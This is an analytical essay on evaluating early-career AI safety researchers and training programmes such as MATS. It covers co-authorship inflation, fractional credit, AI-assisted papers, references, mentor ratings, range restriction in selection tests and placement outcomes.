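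### How co-authorship lengthens CVs

Leibel gives a simple formula for the effect of larger teams. If *N* researchers produce *P* papers with an average of *k* authors each, and all the authors come from that group, the average number of papers per CV is

$$\frac{P\times k}{N}$$

If 20 researchers write ten papers, they average one paper each when every paper has two authors and three each when every paper has six, even though the field gets ten papers in both cases.

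Team size also affects the share of trainees who have published at all. Suppose one programme puts 12 trainees into three teams of four, and each team finishes a paper. Another has 12 trainees working alone, and six each finish one. The first programme has a 100% publication rate from three papers, while the second has a 50% rate from six.

Leibel tested whether larger teams explain why early-career researchers now have longer publication lists. The study's largest sample includes more than 200,000 researchers at Western institutions, and its main sample includes 90,735. The table compares researchers who first published in 2011–2014 with those who first published in 1996–1999, over the first ten years of each career. The last column divides credit for each paper among its authors.

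| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Output after dividing credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environment | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

The increase is one or two papers per person, and larger teams account for nearly all of it. Leibel ran 16 versions of the analysis for each field, using different databases and rules for sharing credit. The fall in the life sciences held up, but the 8% rise in chemistry did not.

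Computer science is not among the five fields, and the main sample includes only people who published for at least ten years, which few new alignment researchers have done. (A wider sample with a five-year minimum showed an even clearer decline.) The records also end in 2024, too early to show much of the effect of AI tools. So a funder can't use the study to estimate how much co-authorship inflates the CVs of MATS fellows. But the formula is only arithmetic, so it applies to them as well as to chemists.

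### Dividing the credit for a paper

The simplest kind of fractional counting gives each of *n* authors 1/*n* of a paper. Leibel uses a weighted version called the A-index. It assumes that the authors' shares add up to one and get smaller down the list, treats every division that fits those rules as equally likely, and takes the average. The author in position *i* then receives

$$E(x_i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\frac{1}{j}$$

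On a paper with five authors, the first gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5, or about 0.46, of the credit. Last authors usually do more than middle authors, so Leibel gives the last author the second-largest share and moves the middle authors down one place.

| Position | Whole counting | Equal shares | Weighted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (Elif) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Second | 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
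| Third | 1 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Last (Elif's mentor) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Equal shares give too little credit to Elif, who did most of the work, and too much to someone like Chloe. If Chloe is fourth of five on her workshop paper, the weighted version gives her 0.04, which seems about right for contributing some graphs.

Weighted counting has a different problem with mentored newcomers, which is that it doesn't show who planned the work. The first author has usually done the most work on a paper, but a fellow can do that while following a mentor's detailed plan. Elif would get 0.46 whether she designed the monitor or only built it.

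The order of names can mislead in other ways. If Elif and a colleague contributed equally and a coin toss put Elif second, the formula would give her 0.16 and the colleague 0.46. An analyst who noticed the label "joint first author" could average the two scores and give each researcher 0.31. Mathematicians often list authors alphabetically, which is one reason Leibel left mathematics out. If a theoretical alignment stream followed the same custom, weighted counting would favor people whose surnames come early in the alphabet.

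Neither method changes the date of a first publication, so Chloe still published in her fourth month, however small her share. A funder could instead measure how long a trainee takes to accumulate, say, 0.4 of a paper. Elif would reach that total with one paper, while Chloe would need ten like her first. But the threshold is arbitrary, and in a programme that works in teams of four, only one member of each team could reach it with the first paper.

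### When AI tools make papers cheaper

A trainee can now ask a coding agent to run an existing safety test on three new models, plot the results and draft the text. A few years ago the same work might have taken a month and would have shown that the trainee could program, handle data and write, but now it may show only that they could describe the task.

Suppose half of all trainees can run a research project independently. Without AI tools, 60% of those trainees and 20% of the others publish within a year. With the tools, the figures rise to 90% and 60%.

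| | Without AI tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a trainee with a paper is capable | 75% | 60% |
| Chance that a trainee without one is capable | 33% | 20% |

A paper becomes weaker evidence of ability, while the lack of one becomes stronger evidence against it, at least for people who are free to publish and aren't on a slow project. The example assumes that the tools help weaker trainees more. If the tools raised the capable group to 90% and left the others at 20%, a trainee with a paper would have an 82% chance of being capable, so a paper would be better evidence than before.

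The experience of arXiv's moderators suggests that many of the extra papers are poor. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when the submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault (2026) reported on the news site 404 Media that arXiv has received more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more dense, AI-written ones. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council said that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers.

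On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. arXiv called the limits a stopgap while it works out what authors should do with AI tools and improves its moderation. Submissions still rose about 4% in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The cap is meant to protect moderators' time and won't do much to make a newcomer's CV more informative. It allows 24 papers a year, far more than any trainee needs to look productive. As the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out, it applies to the submitter and not to every author, so large collaborations can take turns submitting. Five people who name one another as coauthors on every paper could each list ten new preprints a month.

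Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, objects that how quickly science enters the record now depends on how much time volunteers have. Someone with AI agents running analyses overnight can get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi argues that this is still human science because people choose the questions. If a trainee gets twice as many sound results by using AI well, she is more productive, and a funder shouldn't mark her down for it. But the funder still needs to know whether she chose the question and would notice if the agent made a mistake.

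Computer scientists are trying to find out directly what a publication shows about its author. STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, changed its rules for 2027 because AI can now help people solve important open problems without understanding them. A paper produced this way could be correct and valuable but give a funder almost no information about its author. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that ICLR, one of the main venues for alignment papers, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before. STOC itself received about 800 in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. It now lists 1,665, even though it allows each author no more than five.

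STOC also makes submissions public, with the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the result and the main ideas behind the proof. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A funder could require a similar video at little expense. However, an author can rehearse an AI-written script, so live questions would be a better check.

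Other conferences have different rules on AI-generated text. FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability in computing, banned it in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama et al., 2026) replaced the ban with a requirement to disclose its use. A 2027 FAccT paper is therefore weaker evidence of its authors' writing ability than a 2026 one.

The computer vision conference CVPR limits each author to 25 papers. For 2027, it also limited each person to one paper on which no author has previously had work accepted at certain venues. A trainee can avoid the one-paper limit by writing with an established co-author, which makes it even harder to separate the trainee's record from the mentor's.

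A funder could also reduce the reward for volume by asking each applicant to choose three works and considering only those. Trainees would then have little reason to produce a thin fourth one, and selectors would have time to read all three.

### Whether early papers predict later research

Even if a funder knew exactly what Elif contributed to her first paper, the paper would help with a funding decision only if people who do well early tend to do useful research later. The evidence on this is mixed, and none of it measures usefulness directly.

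In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) studied people who trained as both doctors and scientists in the United States. For 255 graduates of two universities, they had the number of papers from the doctorate, the number as first author, and the standing of the journals. A machine-learning model using these along with grades, test scores and other data could not predict which graduates would end up in a workplace that suited the training, such as a university or a drug company, rather than in private practice or consulting.

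That result should worry anyone who treats a publication count as a forecast, but the study is a limited test. It measured the type of workplace people went to, and a person can do poor research at a university. Students at the two universities averaged 5.4 papers from the doctorate, so the study mostly compared people who had several papers with people who had more. All of them had also passed a selective admissions process, which leaves less variation to measure. A funder choosing among applicants who haven't been screened sees a wider range.

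Papers a researcher published before entering a programme can reflect opportunity as well as talent. *Sociodemographic factors and research experience impact MD-PhD program acceptance* analysed 15,156 applicants from 2014 to 2021 and found that acceptance was associated with publications, research experience and family income. Applicants whose families could support them may have had more chances to join a laboratory and get onto a paper.

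Some studies have found that early success predicts later success. Bornmann and Williams (2017), in *Can the Journal Impact Factor Be Used as a Criterion*, followed 3,976 researchers who first published in 1998 and were still publishing in 2012. Those who had more of their early papers in highly cited journals tended to write more highly cited papers later, adjusting for field and year. The effects were low to medium, and Bornmann and Williams advise against using journal rank as the only criterion.

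Laurance and colleagues (2013) followed nearly 200 biologists and environmental scientists and found that early publication was closely related to long-term publication. Hirsch (2007), who invented the h-index, found that among physicists the h-index and total citations predicted later achievement better than the number of papers did. So even where early records have some predictive value, a plain paper count may be one of the weaker ways to use them.

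These results probably make early papers look more predictive than they would be for a new fellow. Bornmann and Williams acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone who started fast and had stopped publishing by 2012. Cumulative advantage, the theory that success brings resources that lead to more success, could also contribute. If funders give money to whoever publishes first, that money will help those people publish more later. Early papers would then predict later ones even if the people who published first had started with the same ability as everyone else.

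The closest evidence for alignment comes from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which also supplied the cohort table. It used information from fellows' applications to predict who would have a publication afterwards. The model's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.78 across four cohorts. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen fellow who published above a randomly chosen one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

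That would be a useful level of accuracy, but MATS built and tested each model on the same fellows, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. The cohorts were also small, and the 95% interval for cohort 6.0 runs from 0.54 to 0.88.

In cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the strongest single predictor of publication was a score for the applicant's past publications. MATS calls this unsurprising, and it is partly circular. A fellow who arrives with two papers may be talented, but may also have a productive former supervisor who keeps adding them to projects, or a third paper already under review. The last possibility matters most for cohort 9.0, whose members had only a few months to publish. To avoid this circularity, MATS could check whether the same score predicts an outcome other than papers, such as whether another team used the fellow's work.

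### Inflating the count and bringing forward the date

Once trainees know that a funder is counting publications, they can improve their numbers without doing more research. One way is gift authorship, which means listing someone as an author who contributed little or nothing. Suppose five friends each write one paper, and finish in months 4, 7, 9, 12 and 18. If each paper lists only the person who wrote it, each friend has one paper and the average wait for a first publication is ten months. If every paper lists all five friends, each has five papers and a first publication in month 4.

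Equal fractional counting removes the gain in volume, because five fifths make one paper. It doesn't change the dates, so the group still appears to have become productive six months sooner on average. A funder can reduce this problem by dating a trainee's productivity from the first paper where they did a substantial part of the work, and asking them to say which part. Leibel mentions some evidence that early-career researchers get authorship for comparatively small contributions, so the problem can arise without trainees conspiring.

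Fractional counting doesn't correct for splitting one result into several papers ("salami slicing"), since three thin papers get three times the credit of one good one. Splitting can also make a researcher's first publication date earlier, because the first slice is ready before the whole study is.

It is hard to tell how common splitting is. Leibel cites a study of French evolutionary biologists in which junior researchers employed in 2015 had almost twice as many papers as those employed in 2003. The study interpreted such growth as evidence of splitting, but Leibel's results show that co-authorship could also produce it. Gault reports that split papers on arXiv were increasing by October 2026. This does not contradict Leibel's results, because Leibel's data stop in 2024 and AI has made each extra paper easier to write.

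A trainee can also list a workshop paper as a conference paper. NeurIPS and other large conferences host workshops that often accept short or unfinished work, and "NeurIPS 2026" on a CV looks much better than the name of a workshop held there. A selector can check by looking for the title in the main conference's list of accepted papers.

An honest CV can also lead to the same work being counted more than once. If Amara presents her test at a workshop, posts a preprint and then publishes it at a conference, an automated search could count three papers. The analyst should treat them as one piece of work and date it from the earliest version that contains the main result.

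## Judging researchers by references, mentor ratings and tests

Elif's paper doesn't show whether she designed her sabotage monitor or built it to her mentor's plan. A funder could ask her mentor, who knows. It could also have somebody grade her plan for the next project, or set her a problem and see how she tackles it. A funder can use these methods to credit work that no database lists, but they depend on the rater's honesty and judgement, and people can game them too.

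### What funders say they look for

According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, its grantmakers want a track record of valuable work and a theory of change, meaning a concrete account of how the work would reduce AI risk. People new to AI safety can still get a grant if other signs suggest they may do great work. The fund accepts a high risk of failure if success would be very valuable, but tries to screen out projects that could do harm, for example by speeding up AI progress.

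One fund manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. The other managers can read that assessment before adding their own scores, so the scores aren't independent. The fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Averaging can also work against the risky projects that the fund wants to back. With a threshold of 2.5, scores of 3, 3 and 2 would pass, while scores of 5, 5 and −3 would fail, although two of the three managers thought the second project outstanding. The fund may intend this, since the third manager thought that project harmful.

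Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* supports people entering the field. Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget, a transcript and a two-page CV. Coefficient Giving looks for people who have thought hard about catastrophic risks, have the skills to help, and can't get enough money elsewhere. Staff may consult outside advisers or hold a brief interview. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began evaluating these applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which makes similar grants, for several weeks.

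The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to EA Funds, which ran it. In *Closing the LTFF*, a departing manager explains that the fund relied largely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded. The managers didn't let a new team take over the fund's name, mainly because its record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. If so, a donor couldn't have learned much about its decisions from any list of criteria.

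The Survival and Flourishing Fund also relies on chosen individuals. Its 2026 money comes from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. A researcher working alone needs a sponsoring organisation to apply. Applications normally go first to "speculators", trusted people picked by Tallinn or an adviser, who can approve an early grant. Of the applications that reached the main evaluation in past rounds, more than 95% had already received one. A panel of "recommenders" then proposes grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that the funder also set how far to defer to each recommender.

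The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a public funder, uses a more conventional process for its Alignment Project. In the first round, it assessed over 800 applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor, according to AISI's call for applications. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then considered the full proposals, and AISI funded 60.

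None of these criteria mentions a number of papers, although "track record" and "team capability" could easily include one. The criteria describe what grantmakers intend to reward, and a grantmaker may sincerely believe that she rewards a clear plan when she mostly responds to a familiar name. To check this, an outsider would need the applications and scores, including those of rejected applicants. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, plans quarterly reports on what it funds and why. These will help, but readers will still learn little about the rejections.

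### What employers told MATS

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The strongest signal for them was having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. MATS Research reports that this gives much richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications.

Senior people are scarce, and each can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. An organisation therefore looks for people who need very little supervision, and it has little room for hiring mistakes. Someone who has shared an office with a candidate for three months knows how much help she needed.

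Even three months may be too short to judge a researcher. Some interviewees wanted longer periods of observation because, they said, fellowship projects often don't show whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. A funder has the same doubt about Elif. Other interviewees suggested four-week work trials purely for hiring, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but produce less research.

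These interviews are good evidence of what employers prefer, but not of whether those preferences lead to good choices. Employers seldom find out how the people they rejected would have done. One person conducted and analysed all the interviews, and MATS Research calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also has a stake in the answer, because a fellowship supplies the observation and references that the employers said they wanted.

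### References

A reference is useful if the reader knows the referee's standards. The interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic letters, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They proposed a standard form on which a mentor would assess research taste (the ability to choose promising questions), speed, communication and independence.

Applicants to the summer 2026 MATS cohort could name two referees, and MATS used an AI model to sort the referees by type. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* counts applicants as successful if at least one research stream put them on its ranked list, the last step before offers. Of 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation, 49 (19.6%) succeeded, compared with 7.2% of the other 1,953.

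Some of that gap is artificial. The applicants without a referee in the field include 412 with no recorded referee at all, many of whom MATS had rejected before it collected references. Only three of the 412 made a list. Excluding them, 19.6% of applicants with a referee in the field made a list, compared with 8.9% of those without. Applicants with such a referee were still about twice as likely to succeed, but they had often worked in the field, so they may simply have been better prepared. Among the 791 finalists for experimental research, having such a referee predicted success only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.57).

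MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* follows 86 fellows from the previous cohort into the programme. Mentors gave the 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 an average of 7.31. Judging by the spread of the ratings, this gap is less than one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Among 59 fellows with complete data, referee type added nothing to the predictions MATS's own reviewers had made from the applications.

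None of this tests the employers' claim, because MATS analysed who the referees were, not what they wrote. Its analysis treats a lukewarm letter from a well-known lab the same as an enthusiastic one. To test the claim, MATS would need to record referees' answers on a fixed scale and compare them with how the fellows later did.

Referees lose nothing by inflating their letters. They can also trade favours, with one team lead praising another's trainee and getting the same in return. Inflated ratings vary little; for instance, a referee may have placed eight of the last ten people in the top 5%. Trading shows up when two referees keep recommending each other's trainees. Only someone who keeps the letters from several rounds can see these patterns, and funders could pool their letters.

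The best check in the meantime is a short call to the referee, with factual questions like those a funder would ask about confidential work. The caller could ask what Elif decided without help, where she ranks among the last ten people the referee supervised, and who ranked above her. Two 20-minute calls for each of 120 finalists would take 80 hours. A referee can still lie on the phone, but would have to invent details that a colleague might contradict.

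### Mentor ratings

MATS mentors rate their fellows for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment (roughly, commitment to the field's aims), and MATS averages the four ratings into one score. Fellows rated highly on one tend to be rated highly on the others, so the ratings provide less evidence about each fellow than four independent measures would.

MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis, which finds the combination of ratings on which fellows differ most and calculates how much of the total variation it accounts for. In cohorts 6 to 9, a single factor explained 62%, 60%, 66% and 69%, from samples of 95, 76, 106 and 93 fellows. All four ratings contributed about equally to it. In that case, the factor's share is roughly

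$$\frac{1+3\bar r}{4}$$

where *r̄* is the average correlation between two ratings. Unrelated ratings would give 25% and identical ones 100%. Shares of 60% to 69% imply an average correlation of about 0.47 to 0.59, and at 0.5, four ratings contain about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. A funder who sees four scores of 8 should not treat them as four separate recommendations.

MATS attributes the pattern to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. That is probably part of the explanation, but good researchers may also know more about AI safety. A second factor explained 21% to 23% of the variance in every cohort, so the four ratings don't all measure quite the same thing. MATS advises against reading much into this second factor.

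The scores are also close together. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives averages between 7.2 and 7.5 for all four cohorts. In cohort 8, the middle half of fellows scored between 6.56 and 7.75, so a mentor who was 1.2 points more generous could move a fellow from the bottom quarter to the top quarter. The steady averages also don't prove that quality was steady, since mentors may grade each fellow against others they have seen recently.

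Mentors have reasons to rate their fellows generously. A successful fellow reflects well on them, and they may want the project to continue because their own names will be on the paper. Comparing each score with the mentor's average would normally correct for this, but a MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so most mentors would need several cohorts to build up a meaningful average.

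A quicker check is to have outsiders judge a random sample of fellows from their code, notes and drafts, without seeing the mentors' scores. Judging 30 fellows at three hours each would take 90 hours. If the mentors' scores were consistently higher than the outsiders', or hardly related to them, the funder would know to discount the mentors' scores. Some disagreement is normal, because the outsiders didn't see how much help each fellow needed.

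### Whether anyone has tested mentor ratings against later work

No one has published a test of whether highly rated MATS fellows go on to do better research. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists eight analyses. Several use mentor ratings as the outcome to predict and one uses publications, but none compares the two. MATS nevertheless calls the ratings the cleaner measure of whether a fellow did well.

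MATS could run a first test in an afternoon, because it already holds both mentor ratings and publication records and can match them by person. Cohort 6 has 95 rated fellows and has had more than two years to publish. That sample would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.28. However, the test would have all the faults of publication counts, and mentors may also help the fellows they rate highly to publish.

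In winter 2023–24, MATS collected mentors' predictions for 56 scholars. Mentors predicted a paper at a top conference for 77% of them and a job offer from an AI lab for 41%. Nearly three years later, anyone with the scholars' names could also check how many predictions came true, and whether the scholars expected to succeed did so more often than the others. The second question is more important, because a mentor who predicts success for everyone can often be right without helping anyone choose between candidates.

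In the most informative test, independent researchers would read each fellow's later work, including forum posts and any unpublished work that companies will share, and judge its usefulness without knowing the mentor's rating. If two reviewers each spent two hours on each of 95 fellows, this would take 380 hours of expert time. That is a lot, but every funder that relies on MATS mentors' opinions would benefit.

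### What predicts a mentor's rating

MATS has compared mentor ratings with other information about its fellows. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines education, experience, a coding test and, for later cohorts, reviewers' scores. *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* uses only the coding test. A third analysis uses reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans. The number of fellows is in brackets.

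| Compared with mentor ratings | Cohort 7 | Cohort 8 | Cohort 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application features: share of variance explained | 8% (57) | 34% (67) | 26% (55) |
| Coding test: correlation | −0.11 (57) | −0.18 (70) | 0.02 (71) |
| Research plan: correlation | 0.23 (72) | 0.11 (98) | 0.06 (86) |

The top row makes applications look more informative than they are. As with its publication models, MATS tested each one on the fellows it had used to build it. With *p* meaningless inputs and *n* people, the share explained would still average

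$$\frac{p}{n-1}$$

MATS seems to have used five inputs for cohort 7 and nine for each of the other two cohorts. With that many inputs, random numbers would have explained about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation. The standard adjustment for the number of inputs reduces the three results to about zero, 23% and 12%.

Mentors' ratings are noisy, which limits how well any measure could predict them. If two mentors' ratings of the same fellow had a correlation of 0.5, even perfect knowledge of the fellow's true performance would explain only half the variation in one mentor's ratings. Some fellows have had more than one evaluation, so MATS could estimate that correlation.

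Human reviewers did better than a simple automated method. In MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four scores from human reviewers explained 16% of the variation among 86 fellows in cohort 8 and 18% among 59 in cohort 9. Counts of skills that a language model extracted from the same people's applications explained 5% and 6%, hardly more than random numbers would. MATS calls this comparison unfair because its current system does much more with the extracted skills than count them.

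### Why a useful test can look useless

Scores on the coding test predicted admission fairly well in all three cohorts, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78 among 499, 894 and 924 applicants. But fellows with higher scores did not get better ratings from their mentors. MATS calls this a paradox and considers it significant evidence against using the test in selection.

There is a simpler explanation, which statisticians call range restriction. Basketball coaches pick tall players, so height may say little about who scores most within a professional team, but it would be wrong to conclude that height doesn't matter in basketball. If a test has a correlation of *r* with performance among all applicants, and a programme admits people on their test scores alone, the correlation among those admitted is about

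$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

Here *u* is the spread of test scores among the people admitted, divided by the spread among all applicants. For a programme that takes the top 5%, *u* is about 0.37 if the scores follow a bell curve. A strong correlation of 0.5 among all applicants would then shrink to 0.21 among those admitted. In a group of 70 fellows, random variation could easily hide a correlation that small.

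MATS didn't admit people on the test alone, so its fellows' scores probably vary more than that. But using several criteria creates another distortion. If a programme marks applicants out of 10 for coding and for research judgement, and admits anyone with a total of at least 12, someone with 3 for coding needs 9 for judgement, while someone with 9 for coding needs only 3. Among those admitted, better coders will tend to have worse judgement, even if the two skills are unrelated among applicants. The slightly negative correlations in cohorts 7 and 8 are consistent with this.

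The test may also look better at predicting admission than it was, because the analysis gives a score of zero to anyone caught cheating, and those people were presumably unlikely to get in.

So the results are compatible with both a worthless test and a fairly good one. They suggest that MATS shouldn't use small differences in coding scores to choose between people who are strong enough to get in anyway, but they can't show what would happen if it admitted people with very low scores. The correlations alone don't justify dropping the test, though doing so could still be sensible if it takes up applicants' time and the reviewers learn as much from other materials.

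The same caution applies to two other disappointing results. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that, among 87 finalists for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS's overall application score had a correlation of only 0.05 (95% interval −0.17 to 0.26) with a five-hour engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI ran independently. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection. Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues found in *A Critical Disconnect* that application data did not correlate with junior doctors' later performance at five emergency medicine programmes, which had also chosen their trainees from a larger pool.

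*Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* reports that interview scores for a student effective altruism programme failed to predict how involved participants later became. Range restriction could explain this in autumn 2018, when the organisers interviewed 37 people for about 15 places. It explains the spring results less well, because the organisers admitted most applicants in those rounds. But each spring round had only 22 interviews, so a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed.

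A programme can reduce the problem by giving everyone the test and keeping the scores sealed until it has made its offers. Selectors then can't choose people for their scores, although they may still favour good coders for other reasons. The test itself is almost the only cost. Admitting some low scorers at random would be more informative, but ten of them would cost $408,000 at Kidd's figure of $40,800 per additional fellow, and ten is still a very small sample.

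### Graded research plans

Reviewers score the research plan that each MATS fellow writes. The correlation between these scores and mentor ratings was 0.23 in cohort 7 and declined over the next two cohorts. Even the cohort 7 correlation is barely distinguishable from zero (95% interval from about 0 to 0.44), so the decline may be chance. MATS also changed the scoring guide for cohort 9. The plan scores had almost no correlation with later publications.

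MATS concludes, correctly, that plan scores are a poor substitute for mentor ratings, but this doesn't show that the mentors are right. A reviewer with no stake in the project might notice that its question isn't worth answering, while the mentor who suggested the question gives the fellow an 8 for doing the project well. Until somebody compares both scores with later work, a funder has no good reason to trust either one alone.

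Plans are easy to polish, because a mentor can supply the main idea and a language model can add the risks, milestones and fallback options that reviewers like to see. A borrowed plan tends to become obvious when the work goes wrong, because the fellow doesn't know which parts can change. A reviewer could therefore wait three weeks and then spend 20 minutes asking each fellow what they have changed and why, which would take 40 hours for 120 fellows. MATS also values the plans because they make fellows think, which is a good reason to keep them even if the scores predict nothing.

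### Work tests and help from AI

In a work test, every applicant does the same small piece of research, so someone with no publications or connections can compete with a student who has a strong reference. For the summer 2026 cohort, many MATS streams used a test of research taste in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction.

MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took the test. Streams ranked 47% of those in the top grade and 12% of those in the bottom one. The test score predicted success about as well as MATS's overall application score did (AUCs of 0.63 and 0.62), and the two scores were almost unrelated, so the test may add something new. But the streams had asked for the test and could take the results into account, so their preference for people who did well isn't surprising. Mentors had not yet rated this cohort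 when MATS did the analysis.

MATS flagged 24 of the 393 for misusing AI tools. They scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the 55 people in the top grade, who averaged 64.4. Streams ranked only three of the 24, so the flags worked for the people MATS caught. But the scores don't show how many of the 55 had undetected AI help.

Applicants use AI in their written answers too. In MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, an AI-text detector gave a high score to at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose main explanation of their views on AI risk looked AI-written, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation looked human-written. MATS can't tell whether reviewers penalised AI-written text or the answers were worse.

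*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) describes two errors a detector can make, passing machine text as human and flagging human text as machine-made. The chance of the second error grows with the number of answers an applicant writes. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human answers, about 5% of honest people who write five answers will have at least one flagged. That is far below 37%, so most of the flags are probably not simple errors. But some flagged applicants may have written in a second language and used a model to correct their English, and rejecting them for that would be unfair.

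A selector who cares about understanding can let applicants use AI and then ask about their answers in a live conversation, with questions such as "What would change your mind about this direction?" and "Which of these objections is the weakest?" Spending half an hour with each of the 55 people in the top grade would take about 28 hours, plus some preparation. An applicant who used a model well and understood the result would pass, and should, since they will use the same tools in the job.

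### Telling funders what they believe

Many funders want applicants to explain how their work will reduce AI risk. This is reasonable, but grantmakers often publish their own opinions on the subject, so an applicant can read and repeat them.

MATS measured such agreement by asking applicants to rank AI risks and scoring from 0 to 100 how closely their order matched a reference order. In MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. MATS calls the question an effective screen that takes few resources.

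The question certainly takes little effort to use, but the evidence shows only that people who agree with the reference order also appeal to the streams, whose mentors belong to the same field. Some low scorers had probably never thought about AI risk, and the question is useful for finding them. Others may have had a good argument for a different order. Once the order MATS prefers is widely known, the question will mainly identify applicants who haven't heard about it.

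Copied opinions can be hard to spot in one application but are easier to spot across many, if dozens of people suddenly give the same reasons in similar words or one person gives different reasons to different funders. An interviewer can ask an applicant to make the best case against their own project, which is difficult for someone who has only memorised the case for it. A funder can also send a sample of applications to a reviewer who disagrees with its strategy. If that reviewer thinks highly of several people the funder rejected, those applicants deserve a second look. Reviewing 50 applications at 30 minutes each would take 25 hours.

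### Favouring insiders

References, mentor ratings and grant decisions in this field often come from people who know one another. A newcomer who has worked in Berkeley or London can find a referee whom the funder already trusts, while an equally good one in Nairobi may know nobody the funder has heard of. The same few people can also influence several funders. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money was due to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform where funders choose which evaluators to defer to and how much. *Closing the LTFF* gives an expected total of $15 million to $25 million for the platform's first round. If several funders choose the same evaluator, that person's blind spots will affect all of them.

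Insiders can fairly reply that they see work that isn't public. Ben's colleagues know that his monitor works, and Elif's mentor knows that she ran her failed experiment carefully. A funder who ignored such people for the sake of fairness would be back to counting papers, which would be unfair to Ben in a different way.

The MATS data give only a weak test of favouritism. If selectors set a lower bar for insiders, the insiders they admitted should have done worse than the outsiders. In cohort 9, the fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation did slightly better, if there was any difference. But the mentors who rated them belong to the same network and may share its preferences. The averages can also hide a lower bar, because a few outstanding insiders could make up for several who only just got in. Comparing the weakest admitted insiders with the weakest admitted outsiders would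 be a better test, if the raters didn't know which were which.

A funder can ask insiders the same factual questions it asks other referees, and so use what insiders know without relying on whom they like. An applicant with no results then gains much less from having friends among the insiders.

Outsiders first need a way to get someone to observe their work. AISI partly provides this by giving everyone on its shortlist four weeks with a research sponsor. A funder could also pay for the four-week work trials that some employers suggested. If each trial cost a third as much as an additional 12-week MATS fellow, it would cost about $13,600, and 20 trials would cost $272,000. To avoid giving the trials to the same insiders, the funder could choose people using a work test that reviewers mark without seeing names, employers or referees.

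## Judging programmes by jobs, grants and new organisations

A funder who relies on references or mentor ratings has to trust someone's opinion of a researcher. An employer that hires the researcher has backed its opinion with a salary, and the funder can usually confirm the job from a public profile. Training programmes therefore tend to report how many of their alumni work in AI safety, have won further grants or have founded organisations.

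### What these outcomes add to a paper count

Ben has no papers after two years, but he counts as a successful placement from his first day at the company. A policy adviser or research manager who will never write a technical paper also counts. However, Ben would still count if his monitor had never worked, because a job is only an opportunity to do useful work.

Founding an organisation can matter more than any single job, but a count of the founder's papers wouldn't include it. Marius Hobbhahn attended MATS in winter 2022–23 before founding Apollo Research, which he thinks almost certainly wouldn't exist without the programme. In a testimonial on MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he explains that co-founders need to know and trust one another, and that MATS let them watch each other's research without committing to anything.

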